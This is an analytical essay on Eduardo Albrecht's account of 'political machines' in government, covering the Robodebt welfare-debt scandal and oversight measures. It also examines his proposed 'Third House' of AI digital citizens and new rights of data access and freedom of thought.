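# Eduardo Albrecht on citizen agency and democratic oversight of automated government

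## What Albrecht studies and what political machines are

Eduardo Albrecht is a political anthropologist who studies how governments use artificial intelligence to make decisions about the people they govern. He is a professor at Mercy University in New York and has also taught at Columbia University and the City University of New York. He is a former senior fellow of the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, a think tank within the UN system, and a co-founder of Dublr, a company that builds AI stand-ins for populations. In his book *Political Automation* (2025), Albrecht examines the gradual transfer of government decisions from officials to software and how it affects citizens.

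Albrecht built software of this kind before he wrote the book. The curriculum vitae of Albrecht (2024) lists two projects between 2019 and 2022, one for the British foreign ministry and one for the World Bank, that produced conflict prediction software for use in Kenya, Ukraine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Ethiopia. His faculty profile, Mercy University's *Eduardo Zachary Albrecht*, outlines the method. Software collects large quantities of online language and models it alongside satellite imagery and economic indicators to forecast electoral violence, ethnic clashes and similar unrest. Researchers also do fieldwork among the groups involved and use what they learn to revise the models. Albrecht named this combination "prosthetic ethnography". An agency that moved money or staff because of such a forecast would be using what he now calls a political machine. In a summer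 2026 podcast interview, the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Beyond Free Speech*, he described himself as "quite neutral" on whether the technology's net effect is good or bad.

### AI in governance

Albrecht studies how governments use AI to govern. Speaking to Wang (2025) in *AI in Government*, he called this "AI in governance" and distinguished it from the regulation of firms such as Meta and Microsoft. "AI governance" usually means rules for the companies that make and sell AI. A country could hold those companies to demanding standards while its police and welfare offices ran software that no legislator had ever examined.

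Albrecht thinks debate and regulation have concentrated on technology companies. One of his examples is the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. In his essay *Political Machines* (The Global Observatory, 2025), he points out that the compact sets a general goal of transparency and human oversight and calls on technology companies to open up their systems, but does not specifically require transparency for AI that governments deploy. His comments to Wang suggest that the focus on companies comes partly from what regulators can see. A few large companies with famous products are easy to notice, but regulators often do not know where their own governments use AI. Individual bureaus adopt it at the administrative level, and a politician may not know what the local police agency is using.

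Albrecht's own essay makes clear that the contrast is a little too sharp, because governments have begun to write rules for themselves. The European Union's AI Act places stricter requirements on high-risk systems, including those that government agencies use. The Canadian government has a structured method for assessing an algorithmic system before deployment. New Zealand's agencies can sign an Algorithm Charter that commits them to transparency but has no enforcement mechanism. Albrecht raises the practical difficulty that nobody can apply such rules to systems they have not located.

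### Political machines

In The Global Observatory, Albrecht defines political machines as AI systems "used to support or automate government decision-making". (The older American meaning, a party organization that trades jobs and favors for votes, is unrelated.) He says governments already have them in policing, welfare, border control and resource allocation. Frontex, the EU's border agency, uses automated profiling tools to decide which travelers get extra scrutiny.

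The definition covers both a caseworker who reads a risk score and then decides for themselves and software that reaches a decision and sends the letter. Albrecht gave Wang a narrower definition, "AI-driven autonomous decision-making systems", which would exclude the caseworker. The wider definition better fits the rest of what he says. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that in many cases almost no human remains in the loop, while in others an official sits to one side, "co-thinking" with the software. Because of this range, evidence that software gave an official bad advice does not show that officials have handed over the decision.

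Albrecht chose the word "machines" for the mental picture it gives. At a New York panel on AI agents, Carnegie Council's *L'éthique des agents IA dans la gouvernance mondiale* (2026), he said that these systems do more than draft speeches for politicians, and that they make decisions about right and wrong whose consequences people live with.

Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute that political machines are "quite mundane", even a little boring, and far from the Terminator. He describes them as spreading from the bottom up rather than through a central plan. An office with more records than its staff can read gets a tool to deal with them, and another office gets one for some other small problem. In some ways, this has gone on for decades. Albrecht says that once so much data about people exists, administrators have to do something with it, and there is far too much for them to handle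 themselves. As AI improves, the tools take on more complex work.

If this is right, oversight is harder than it would be with one big system. A parliament could summon the director of a single national decision engine and demand to see how it worked, but a great many small tools have no such director. In the interview with Wang, Albrecht describes this as an avalanche made of many snowballs in different parts of government. He gives no count of systems to support the images of the avalanche and the tide, and the scattering he describes would make counting difficult.

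### The four layers of data

Albrecht sorts the data on which political machines depend into four layers, starting with the body and moving outward.

States have long recorded people's bodies, and Albrecht traces this first layer back to fingerprinting. Newer instruments record vital signs, facial geometry and gait. In October 2018 Watrix, a company in Beijing, demonstrated software that recognizes people by the way they walk. Unlike a clerk taking fingerprints, a camera can record someone crossing a street without their knowledge. He also sees data collection moving closer to the body, from cameras to wearable devices to brain implants.

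Albrecht places thoughts and emotions above the body. Sentiment analysis assigns a feeling or attitude to a person based on, for example, a facial expression or the wording of a social media post. Personality profiling classifies people by their perceived dispositions. Such data is less reliable than a fingerprint, which an examiner can check against the finger. An emotion that software reads from a face is a guess about something no one else can observe directly. Albrecht worries that governments ascribe a thought to a person and then act on it in ways that can affect the person's livelihood.

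The third layer is relationships, meaning how people connect with one another and how they feel about each other and about political ideologies and events. The usual technique is network analysis, which treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. From a list of who phones whom, for example, software can identify the best-connected member of a group without access to what anyone said. It can also identify someone as part of the group even if they supplied no data, because the other members' records contain that person's number.

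The last layer is the environment, which Albrecht calls more "ethereal". It covers physical surroundings, including air temperature, as well as economic conditions, political indicators and relations between states. Some of this data comes from Earth observation satellites, and Albrecht's own forecasts of unrest used satellite imagery. Such data describes places more than people, but it can still affect how a government treats an individual. If a model marks a district as likely to turn violent, people who live there may get more police patrols or more aid, regardless of what they have done themselves.

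Together, Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute, the four layers create a digital version of citizens, and the state has a relationship with that version "as opposed to the real human beings". In a typical sequence, sensors and records supply data about a person, software assembles the data into a profile and compares it with known patterns, and an office acts on the result. The person feels the effect without having dealt with an official at any point. Albrecht pictures the human body left on the outskirts of power while political machines and data settle matters between them. (This digital version differs from the "digital citizen" of his later proposal, an AI agent that would represent one person's preferences and remain under that person's control. Governments and their partners compile the digital version, and most people have little idea what is in it.)

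This single double is in some tension with the scattered offices in Albrecht's account of political machines. If bureaus acquire their tools separately, for separate problems, then a person has several partial doubles, one at the tax office and another at the border, and these may contain conflicting information. They become one only where agencies share records and can match the same person across them. The four layers are best read as a description of what a government could assemble. How much a particular government has assembled, and about whom, has to be checked country by country.

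### Driverless government

Albrecht compares the arrangement to a driverless car. The car needs sensors to detect a tree, a bicycle or the edge of the road. A "driverless government", he told Wang, likewise needs information about its environment, including the people in it. In *Political Automation*, an interview for his old university, John Cabot, he used the phrase for automated systems that make consequential decisions from patterns in citizens' data.

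Albrecht's comparison deliberately emphasizes the sensors. He regards AI as only one part of the machinery, and he thinks the larger change is that governments now have so much data about individuals, which they previously lacked. At the Carnegie Council he described AI as the latest in a series of transformations over the past fifty years, after digital records, the internet, the cloud and big data. A government could therefore replace one kind of AI model with a fairer or more accurate one without resolving most of his concerns, because it would still be dealing with people through their data.

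The comparison with a driverless car fails in two ways. Passengers in the car choose the destination, but under driverless government it is much less clear who chose it. The car's sensors also point outward to detect things to avoid, whereas the sensors of a driverless government detect the citizens, who are its passengers.

Albrecht connects all this to *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott, whom he names as one of his favorite authors. Scott described how states made their populations "legible" by imposing permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, so that distant officials could tax and conscript people they would never meet. These records left out most of what local people knew, and grand schemes that relied on them, such as Soviet collective farming, went badly wrong. Albrecht puts more stress on self-deception. In his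 account, bureaucracies congratulate themselves on becoming more rational and efficient while losing sight of the human component, until the illusion reaches a tipping point and collapses.

Scott's states had thin records, while the governments Albrecht describes have more data than they can read. This weakens the parallel less than one might expect, because an office that consults only a profile, however detailed, can still be wrong about the person. A second difference matters more. Scott thought legibility led to catastrophe only when combined with rulers who had extreme confidence in their plans, an authoritarian state willing to impose them, and a society too weak to resist. By that reasoning, automated government in a country with working courts and active campaigners is more likely to produce many separate injustices than a general collapse.

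### Algocracy

Albrecht takes the word "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithms, from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who developed it in research on programmers in India who worked remotely for American companies. Aneesh used it for a way of organizing work in which the software's design, more than a manager's orders, determines what a worker can do. Albrecht applies the word to the state and shifts the emphasis from control to opacity. In his essay for The Global Observatory, he describes algocracy as a condition in which the public has little understanding of how decisions affecting it are made. He cites studies by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, which found meaningful transparency measures in very few of the government AI systems it surveyed.

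In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher explains why this kind of opacity would damage the legitimacy of public decisions, or their claim to be obeyed. He argues that legitimacy requires more than good results, because the people subject to a decision should also be able to understand the reasoning and take some part in it. An algorithm they cannot follow prevents this, even if it decides better than an official would.

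Albrecht likewise warns that opaque rule by algorithms could undermine the state's legitimacy while seeming to make the state more efficient. On this view, a government could use many political machines without becoming an algocracy, as long as citizens could find out how the machines worked and had some say in what they did.

### The plan of the book

Albrecht's method is comparative and ethnographic. He told John Cabot University that he did fieldwork in several regions and under different systems of government, and interviewed civil rights activists in depth about confronting the state's use of AI. The publisher's description, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces, lists policing, national security and international peacekeeping among his subjects. He also studies different levels of government, including local, state and national authorities, the European Union and the United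 Nations. He thinks the distance between these levels is shrinking, since the same technologies can operate at several of them at once.

Ethnographic fieldwork and interviews can show how people encounter a system and how they interpret it, but not how many such systems exist or how often they make errors.

After an opening chapter, "Political Machines", *Political Automation* alternates between chapters on places (California, Europe, Africa, India and Kenya) and chapters on themes. The thematic chapters are "The Informatized Body" (a title Albrecht had already used for a talk in Rome in 2022), "Mechanics of Expression", "Digitized Biographies" and "The Eye of Nations". A section of photographs follows each thematic chapter, and the sections' headings, Vitals, Emotions, Relations and Context, match the four layers of data in order. The place chapters fill about a third of the 211 pages of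 main text and the thematic chapters about half. Albrecht leaves his proposal for a virtual chamber to legislate on government AI to the 17-page final chapter, "A Third House".

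## What the cases and interviews show about citizens' power

Albrecht believes that political machines have shifted power from citizens to governments. He told John Cabot University that his research had revealed a "striking power imbalance" and that democratic safeguards were proving inadequate against the speed, scale and opacity of AI systems. He makes separate claims about agency (whether people can influence how the state sees and treats them), accountability (whether anyone has to answer for a decision) and legitimacy (whether citizens have good reason to accept it).

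### Agency, accountability and legitimacy

According to the publisher's description of Albrecht's book, government software now helps determine how much privacy people have, how far they can travel, which benefits they get and what they can say in public. Albrecht worries that the people affected cannot answer back. A welfare claimant can argue with a caseworker who has misunderstood them, but a risk score is calculated before it reaches the office, and the claimant may not know it exists.

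Albrecht's better evidence concerns how governments classify people. In The Global Observatory, he cites the AI Now Institute, a research group that documented how predictive policing software disproportionately targets marginalized communities. Anastasopoulos, a scholar of public administration, suggests a general reason for such errors in the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*. AI systems work from past data and statistical averages, whereas a human official can make allowances for an individual. He calls the result "automated majoritarianism", in which typical cases go through quickly while minorities and people in unusual circumstances do badly. Albrecht has much less evidence that governments steer people. He told Wang that AI lets a state nudge citizens toward certain thoughts, which governments could previously do only to a limited extent,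 but he gave no example of a government system that had done so.

Albrecht argues that automated government is hard to hold accountable because outsiders cannot inspect the software, and because the private contractors who build and maintain it have enormous influence over policy. For instance, a contractor may choose how high a score has to be before an agency opens an investigation, and commercial confidentiality can keep that choice secret. Accountability is weaker still when the tools are scattered and politicians may not know about them. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* summarizes a study of six systems, including license plate cameras from a private American company, Flock Safety, and facial recognition vans used by 13 British police forces. These recent cases confirm Albrecht's points about contractors and scattered tools, but they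 do not establish that elected politicians were unaware of the tools.

Albrecht's warning that algocracy could undermine the state's legitimacy rests on his claim that consent and participation erode as government becomes more efficient. At the Carnegie Council, he warned of officials who govern a "fantasy world" of what people think and do, and who make harmful decisions in the sincere belief that they are the best ones. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) offers another philosophical basis for this concern. It treats legitimacy as dependent on people's autonomy, so a technology that damages citizens' ability to govern themselves also damages the state's right to govern them. But this is a theory of what justifies authority, and Albrecht's essay and interviews include no measurements of consent or participation before and after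 an agency automated its decisions.

### Robodebt

Albrecht's most concrete example is Robodebt, an Australian program to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its failure led to a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which made 57 recommendations.

Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the program checked those reports by taking a person's annual income from tax office records, spreading it evenly over the year's fortnights and comparing the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not underreported. It demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

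Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight from July, when the Australian tax year begins, until December, then lost the job and lived on benefits until June. Their income for the year was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. They had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the program would count A$500 as income in each of those 13 fortnights and calculate a debt from A$6,500 they had not earned in that period.

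The method worked only for people whose earnings were stable all year. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have such stable earnings. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Government staff had previously checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the passages of the Royal Commission's report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Automation removed that limit and put the burden of proof on recipients. Some had to account for earnings as far back as 2010, and many could not. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who were too ill, disadvantaged or distressed to respond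 to the letters. The agency marked vulnerable recipients' files to protect them, but the markers often lapsed. Private debt collectors pursued some of the money.

Albrecht understates the number of people affected and overstates the settlement. In The Global Observatory he writes of "thousands" of incorrect debt notices and a settlement of A$1.8 billion. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of some A$4,000 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. (The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims.)

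In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement of about A$112 million. Albrecht's larger figure also appears in news coverage, such as SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*, and seems to combine compensation with refunded and canceled debts. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, SBS reported.

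The program ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, although a government department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal.

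After heavy public criticism, the government paused the program in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the program and concluded in April that it was operating lawfully, and it resumed. The anti-corruption commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

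The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised it that parts of the process were unlawful. A recipient named Deanna Amato had already taken a test case to the Federal Court. In November the government conceded the case and stopped raising debts solely from averages, and in 2020 it reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts.

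### Existing institutions

This history gives some support to Albrecht's view that existing institutions cannot cope with automated government. A Cabinet, an ombudsman and a tribunal all had some authority over Robodebt, and it still lasted more than four years. Part of the problem was that a tribunal ruling helped the person who had appealed, while the program went on applying the same calculation to everyone else.

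However, Robodebt used division and subtraction rather than AI, and anyone with a calculator and a recipient's payslips could have found the mistake. Strictly speaking, it falls outside Albrecht's definition of a political machine. Civil servants developed it as a single national program and ministers announced it in a budget, whereas Albrecht describes many scattered tools that no politician knows about. Officials caused the worst of the opacity by concealing legal advice. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, finds it remarkable how little interest there was in whether the scheme was legal. A new oversight body that relied on the same departments for its information could have been misled just as the Ombudsman was.

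Courts and lawyers eventually stopped Robodebt, and the Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. This came far too late for many people. The Federal Court of Australia refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. Albrecht can fairly cite Robodebt as proof that oversight may arrive years late, but it is poor evidence that software has become too fast or complicated for human institutions to control.

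Authorities sometimes act much earlier. In 2023, Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a welfare fraud detector and one of the six systems in the study above, on real applications. The city dropped it when the pilot showed bias.

### The activist interviews

Albrecht's interviews with rights activists are the most original part of his evidence. He uses them in his book to examine how people have tried to influence government algorithms. In The Global Observatory, he surveys such efforts by region but does not say which of the groups he interviewed.

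His American example is the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. It combines research with art, and its exhibitions have shown thousands of people how the effects of facial recognition differ between demographic groups. European groups concentrate more on policy. AlgorithmWatch maps the systems that governments use and successfully lobbied for amendments to the EU's AI Act that strengthened citizens' rights. In India, the Internet Freedom Foundation has used public interest litigation to make the government disclose more about its technology. Albrecht also cites Vidushi Marda of the free expression group ARTICLE 19, who has described how technical experts and contractors influence predictive policing in India.

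In Kenya, the Lawyers Hub runs forums and workshops on digital rights and technology governance. Albrecht told the Carnegie Council that some of the most innovative thinking he came across while researching the book was from Africa, including ideas about institutions for governing AI, but he did not describe any of these ideas.

In most places, campaigners struggle with the technical complexity of the systems, companies' claims of commercial confidentiality, and opponents who have far more money. A small group may need an engineer to understand a system and a lawyer to obtain the documents before it can say anything useful.

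Interviews with activists are a good way to learn about citizens' power, because activists know which requests for information agencies refuse and which arguments persuade a judge. The victories Albrecht describes in India and Europe also complicate his thesis, since activists won them through courts and legislatures.

Campaigners are a poor guide to how common the harms are, because they tend to hear about software when it goes wrong. They also miss people who never learn that an algorithm affected them, so they could overestimate or underestimate the harms. Albrecht's statement that his data shows safeguards to be inadequate therefore claims more than interviews with activists can support. Estimating how often the software fails would require agencies' records or a sample of ordinary cases.

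### Registers, charters and impact assessments

Albrecht lists several partial remedies, including a Finnish register that documents government AI systems and invites feedback from citizens. The best-known register in Finland belongs to the city of Helsinki, which launched it in 2020 with a short list of mostly chatbots and library tools. A register helps with dispersion only if agencies include the systems they least want people to ask about.

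Canada's approach is stricter, because federal rules make the assessment compulsory. Officials answer a questionnaire about a planned system, and their answers place it in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human has to make the final decision. The rules apply to simple programs as well as AI, so they would cover something like Robodebt. The government updated them in June 2025, and that November it published its first register of federal AI systems, with more than 400 entries. The main weakness is that departments assess their own systems, so Robodebt's designers would have filled in the questionnaire themselves.

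New Zealand's 2020 Algorithm Charter lets agencies judge which of their algorithms are risky enough to need its safeguards. Nobody can enforce it, but Albrecht thinks campaigners can cite its principles against an agency that has signed. He is too generous when he credits New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force with an approach like Canada's. The task force was a temporary advisory body that ended in 2019 with general recommendations, after members complained that the city would not give them a list of its automated systems.

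New York State is now trying to keep such a list. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, the state's chief AI officer, told the Carnegie Council that state policy has required human oversight of agencies' AI decisions since 2024. Fournier-Tombs was deploying a generative AI tool across 51 agencies with 130,000 people, and wanted every agency to report its checks to a dashboard that would show the high-risk uses. A working dashboard would partly address Albrecht's complaint that politicians cannot keep track of these tools, though officials would see the information before citizens did. Fournier-Tombs described the dashboard as an ideal that would take a lot of work.

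The EU's AI Act creates the most extensive duties for public bodies. Before using a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database, although police and migration entries are not public. People can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as welfare and policing until as late as December 2027. High-risk systems that were already on the market for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a European Robodebt.

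The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme avoided that gap by recommending that agencies open their "business rules and algorithms" to independent experts. It also called for plain-language notices about automated decisions, a clear way to seek a review, and a body with the power to audit the systems. It further recommended that public servants have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, which has little to do with technology but addresses the deception that kept Robodebt going in 2017.

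### Mental laziness and a new class divide

When Wang asked about the most urgent risk, Albrecht named mental laziness, by which he means giving up judgments about right and wrong and saying "let the AI decide". He argues that industrial machines made people physically lazy and that thinking machines could make them mentally lazy, which would leave them vulnerable to state and corporate power. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that people are becoming "dumber" in some respects, for example when an algorithm chooses the news they used to find for themselves.

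Albrecht supports this warning with a comparison to industry and with everyday observations, but the observations conflict. At the Carnegie Council, a college teacher in the audience complained that student papers now all sound the same. Albrecht said soon afterward that his own students were "getting really smart" because they had so much knowledge around them. In the interview with Wang, he also uses the comparison to welcome automation, since nobody with a tractor needs to plow a field by hand. The comparison cannot show whether people who hand over political work will lose their judgment or use the time to think about something better.

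He also warns of a class divide between people who understand AI and can direct it and people who are only subject to its decisions. He considers this divide more insidious than older conflicts over money because it affects how people think. People in the second group might come to believe that their government is good and just without knowing where they got the idea.

This is a forecast, and Robodebt gives it only limited support. Robodebt harmed people on income support, many of whom lacked old payslips, legal help or the strength to fight, which are familiar disadvantages of being poor or ill. Still, a good AI assistant might have helped some of them spot the error and write an appeal. Albrecht's answer to the divide is that everyone should have such help because they are citizens.

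Albrecht calls himself an optimist and hopes that AI will take over routine political work, leaving people more time for conversations about their values. His professed neutrality about the machines' net effect is harder to reconcile with his remark to the Carnegie Council that technology is "always harmful" until people create institutions to clean up after it. He also told the Council that most of his book is about the danger of governments losing touch with their populations. His neutrality makes more sense as a view of the tools themselves, since he told John Cabot University that people decide whether AI benefits a community or adds to state power and corporate profits.

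## The argument for a Third House and two new rights

The institution Albrecht most wants people to create is the Third House, a virtual chamber in which AI representatives of citizens would make rules for the government's own AI. His case for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Government AI is too fast and too widespread for human representatives to follow.
2. Rules cannot stop it from nudging people's behavior.
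3. Only AI can keep up with AI.
4. Citizens therefore need AI representatives of their own, and an institution to house them.

### Speed, spread and the avalanche

Albrecht told Wang that representative institutions predate AI and work at a different pace. Citizens must elect representatives, who then go to the capital to deliberate, while software keeps making decisions. He said that even a genius representing New York State could never keep track of every tool in use.

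Speed is the weaker half of this premise. A law covers every decision the software makes, so legislators do not have to match its pace. Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases applies whether a program handles ten cases a day or ten thousand. Slow institutions can act too late, as they did with Robodebt, but when they act they can stop a program for everyone. The spread of the tools is a harder problem because it hides many of them from legislators.

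On the second premise, Albrecht disagrees with many of his colleagues, who want existing institutions to stop AI from nudging people. He thinks this is impossible because nudging is "exactly what it does". He compares it to stopping an avalanche with a fence, and says people should "ride" the avalanche instead. The systems would still influence behavior, but citizens would help decide in which direction. He would also keep ordinary regulation. When Wang asked him where persuasion becomes coercion, he did not draw a line.

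Rules that apply before an agency deploys a system work much like the avalanche fences that engineers build high on Alpine slopes. Those fences hold the snow in place, whereas a fence lower down does little once the snow is moving. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans certain manipulative systems. Albrecht's premise also covers less of government than he implies, since software that ranks benefit claims makes decisions about people without necessarily trying to influence them.

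Albrecht's third premise is that humans cannot control something that is not human, so citizens must "fight fire with fire". This is too strong, because people already control plenty of fast machinery with alarms and monitoring software. The weaker claim that overseers need AI to find and test so many systems is plausible. But an audit office could use AI for that and report to an ordinary parliamentary committee, without AI representatives.

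To justify the Third House, Albrecht also needs to explain why citizens should have AI of their own. He told Wang that governments have put a "turbo" on their power and that citizens need one too. This argument is about who sets the rules, and it would still have some force even if auditors could keep up.

### The chamber and the future of parliaments

According to the publisher's description of Albrecht's book, the Third House would legislate only on AI in government decision-making and would follow principles of direct democracy. It would exist in the cloud, and Albrecht compares it to Roblox and Second Life, online worlds where each player has an avatar. Each person would "drive" a digital citizen by telling it what they consider good and bad, and millions of these digital citizens would together work out rules for political machines. In The Global Observatory, he suggests that people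 could give these instructions through settings or in conversation, and that digital citizens would check whether a machine matched people's preferences before an agency used it.

The Third House would be only loosely a "direct democracy", and is closer to giving every citizen a personal member of parliament. Everyone would have a place in the chamber, but a digital citizen would act there on their behalf. Albrecht acknowledged to the Ralph Bunche Institute that people would be delegating their political preferences to an artificial intelligence.

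For now, Albrecht presents the Third House as an addition to the existing houses. He notes that legislatures have changed before in response to technology and the economy. In his essay, he describes the idea as conceptual and decades away.

Albrecht thinks parliaments may become ceremonial over hundreds of years, as the British monarchy and much of Europe's aristocracy have. He told Wang that some countries might abolish their parliaments while others might leave them with a lot of power. In 2026 he told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the human representative will "eventually be out of a job", though perhaps not for decades.

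He supports this forecast mainly by analogy with monarchs, who lost power to parliaments that could claim to speak for more of the population. Digital citizens would first have to establish a similar claim. The forecast also makes the chamber's narrow remit less reassuring, because a chamber that legislated only on government software would legislate on nearly everything if software came to do most of government's work.

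### A benefits-fraud model in the Third House

Suppose a welfare ministry wants to use a model that gives every housing benefit claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. It plans to stop payment on any claim that scores above 80 until an investigator has looked at it.

The Third House would first have to find out about the ministry's model. Albrecht wants digital citizens to examine systems before agencies use them, but his essay and interviews do not explain who would make the ministry submit the model or what the ministry would have to disclose. The Third House could therefore know as little about scattered tools as parliament does.

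Maria, who receives housing benefit and has irregular work, tells her digital citizen that she accepts fraud checks but wants payments to continue until a person has reviewed the case. Albrecht does not settle who would build and run the software that turns her instruction into a position. He also leaves open what happens to her neighbor, who gives no instructions.

The digital citizens then deliberate. Suppose 45% want to stop payments immediately, 35% agree with Maria, and 20% want no model. If the largest group wins, payments stop. If the chamber instead eliminates the least popular option and counts its supporters' second choices, Maria's option wins by 55% to 45%, assuming they all prefer it to an immediate stop. Albrecht specifies no voting rule, so the same preferences could produce either result. He also describes no protection for claimants against a majority who have never claimed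 benefits.

It is unclear whether the ministry has to obey if Maria's side wins. The word "legislate" suggests that it does. But at the Carnegie Council, Fournier-Tombs asked Albrecht whether he meant an additional agency that would inform decision-makers, and he replied "Exactly". If the chamber is only advisory, the ministry could stop the payments anyway. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) argues that the main problem with AI-enabled deliberation is that those in power can ignore even overwhelming public agreement without consequence.

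Parliament might also have passed a law requiring the ministry to stop payments at once. Albrecht expects the division of authority to vary from place to place, but he gives no procedure for resolving a conflict between the houses. He told the Carnegie Council that deciding what the institution looks like is "not my job". This is reasonable for an anthropologist describing where society may be heading, but it means the Third House is not yet a constitutional design that anyone could adopt.

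### The rights of access and freedom of thought

Albrecht also proposes two rights, which a country could introduce without creating the chamber. If the fraud model flagged Maria's own claim, these rights would probably help her sooner than a vote would.

One of the two rights is access to the data that governments and their partners hold about a person. Albrecht compares it to a Freedom of Information Act for the individual. He wants people to get a simple display, perhaps three visualizations on a phone instead of a giant spreadsheet, that also shows how the government uses their data and what decisions it bases on them. Parts of this right already exist. European data protection law lets people request their data from most organizations, and the US Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see many of the records that federal agencies keep on them. Both laws have exceptions, and people have to know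 which organization or agency to ask.

The other right is freedom of thought, by which Albrecht mainly means the power to reject a view the state has inferred. Suppose Maria discovers that software analyzed her voice on a call to the ministry and labeled her "evasive". She could answer, in Albrecht's words, "That's not what I'm thinking", or explain that her thinking is more nuanced than the label.

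Albrecht argues that free speech no longer gives enough protection. Free speech lets people deliberate, and deliberation produces policies that respond to their needs, which guard against despotism. This works as long as a government has to learn what people think from what they say. If software infers their thoughts from faces, posts and habits, the government can base policy on those inferences before anyone has spoken. Albrecht says deliberation then happens at a "subverbal level", inside the machines. People who are free to speak may still have no way to correct the software's inferences about them.

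This is the most persuasive part of his proposal, and it has some basis in human rights law. Albrecht cites Ahmed Shaheed, then a UN special rapporteur, who called freedom of thought "foundational for many other rights" but "largely unexplored". But someone who really was planning fraud could also say "That's not what I'm thinking", so the person's word cannot always be final. A more workable rule would forbid agencies to penalize anyone solely for an inferred thought. The right would also have done little about Robodebt, which did not involve inferences about people's thoughts.

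Albrecht sometimes uses the phrase for a different protection, one against technology that puts thoughts into people's heads. He worries that brain implants will eventually send information into the body as well as out of it, and that people will struggle to tell which thoughts are their own. A right to contest a label would be little help to someone who believed an implanted idea.

### Three dangers and the tether

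In mid-2026, Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute about three dangers in his proposal. The first is that a government might treat inferred preferences as consent. It could consult a synthetic sample, a set of AI-generated respondents meant to represent a population, and announce that the public had agreed. Albrecht calls this outcome "tyrannical" and insists that authority comes only from the real person. Correctly predicting that a citizen would support a policy does not mean the citizen has approved it.

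The second danger is that AI representatives' deliberations with one another might drift further and further from what real people want. The third is that citizens leave politics to their representatives and stop thinking about it, a form of the mental laziness he warns of elsewhere.

Albrecht proposes a tether, a link that keeps AI representatives answerable to real people. He says the tether must be conscious, meaning that people know it exists and what information passes through it, and that people must control it. The right of access would give people this knowledge, and freedom of thought would let them correct mistakes. His interviewer, Eli Karetny, complained that his phone already seemed tethered to him, distracting him when he wanted to be out hiking. Albrecht agreed that the crucial question was whether the tether was "just another chain".

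The tether gives a clear principle for the first danger and a partial remedy for the second. It does little about the third, because a person who has stopped thinking about politics will not check what their digital citizen does. It is also somewhat unclear which people the tether would connect to. The digital citizens of the Third House take instructions from individuals, but in the 2026 interview Albrecht spoke of consulting "representatives of real communities" about synthetic samples. That would bring back human representatives, whom he considers too slow.

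*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people use a tether in practice. The team opened a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. (Albrecht appears to mean this project when he mentions an experiment called "Habermoot".) An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and can then join debates by itself. It writes an opinion, ranks possible group statements and sometimes drafts one. Users can edit any of this later, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them.

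Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and people have less reason to check a debate on an experimental website than a decision about their benefits. The corrections users did make mostly updated the agent's notes for future debates but left similar mistakes in past ones. The more debates an agent had joined, the more work its user would have to do to correct them.

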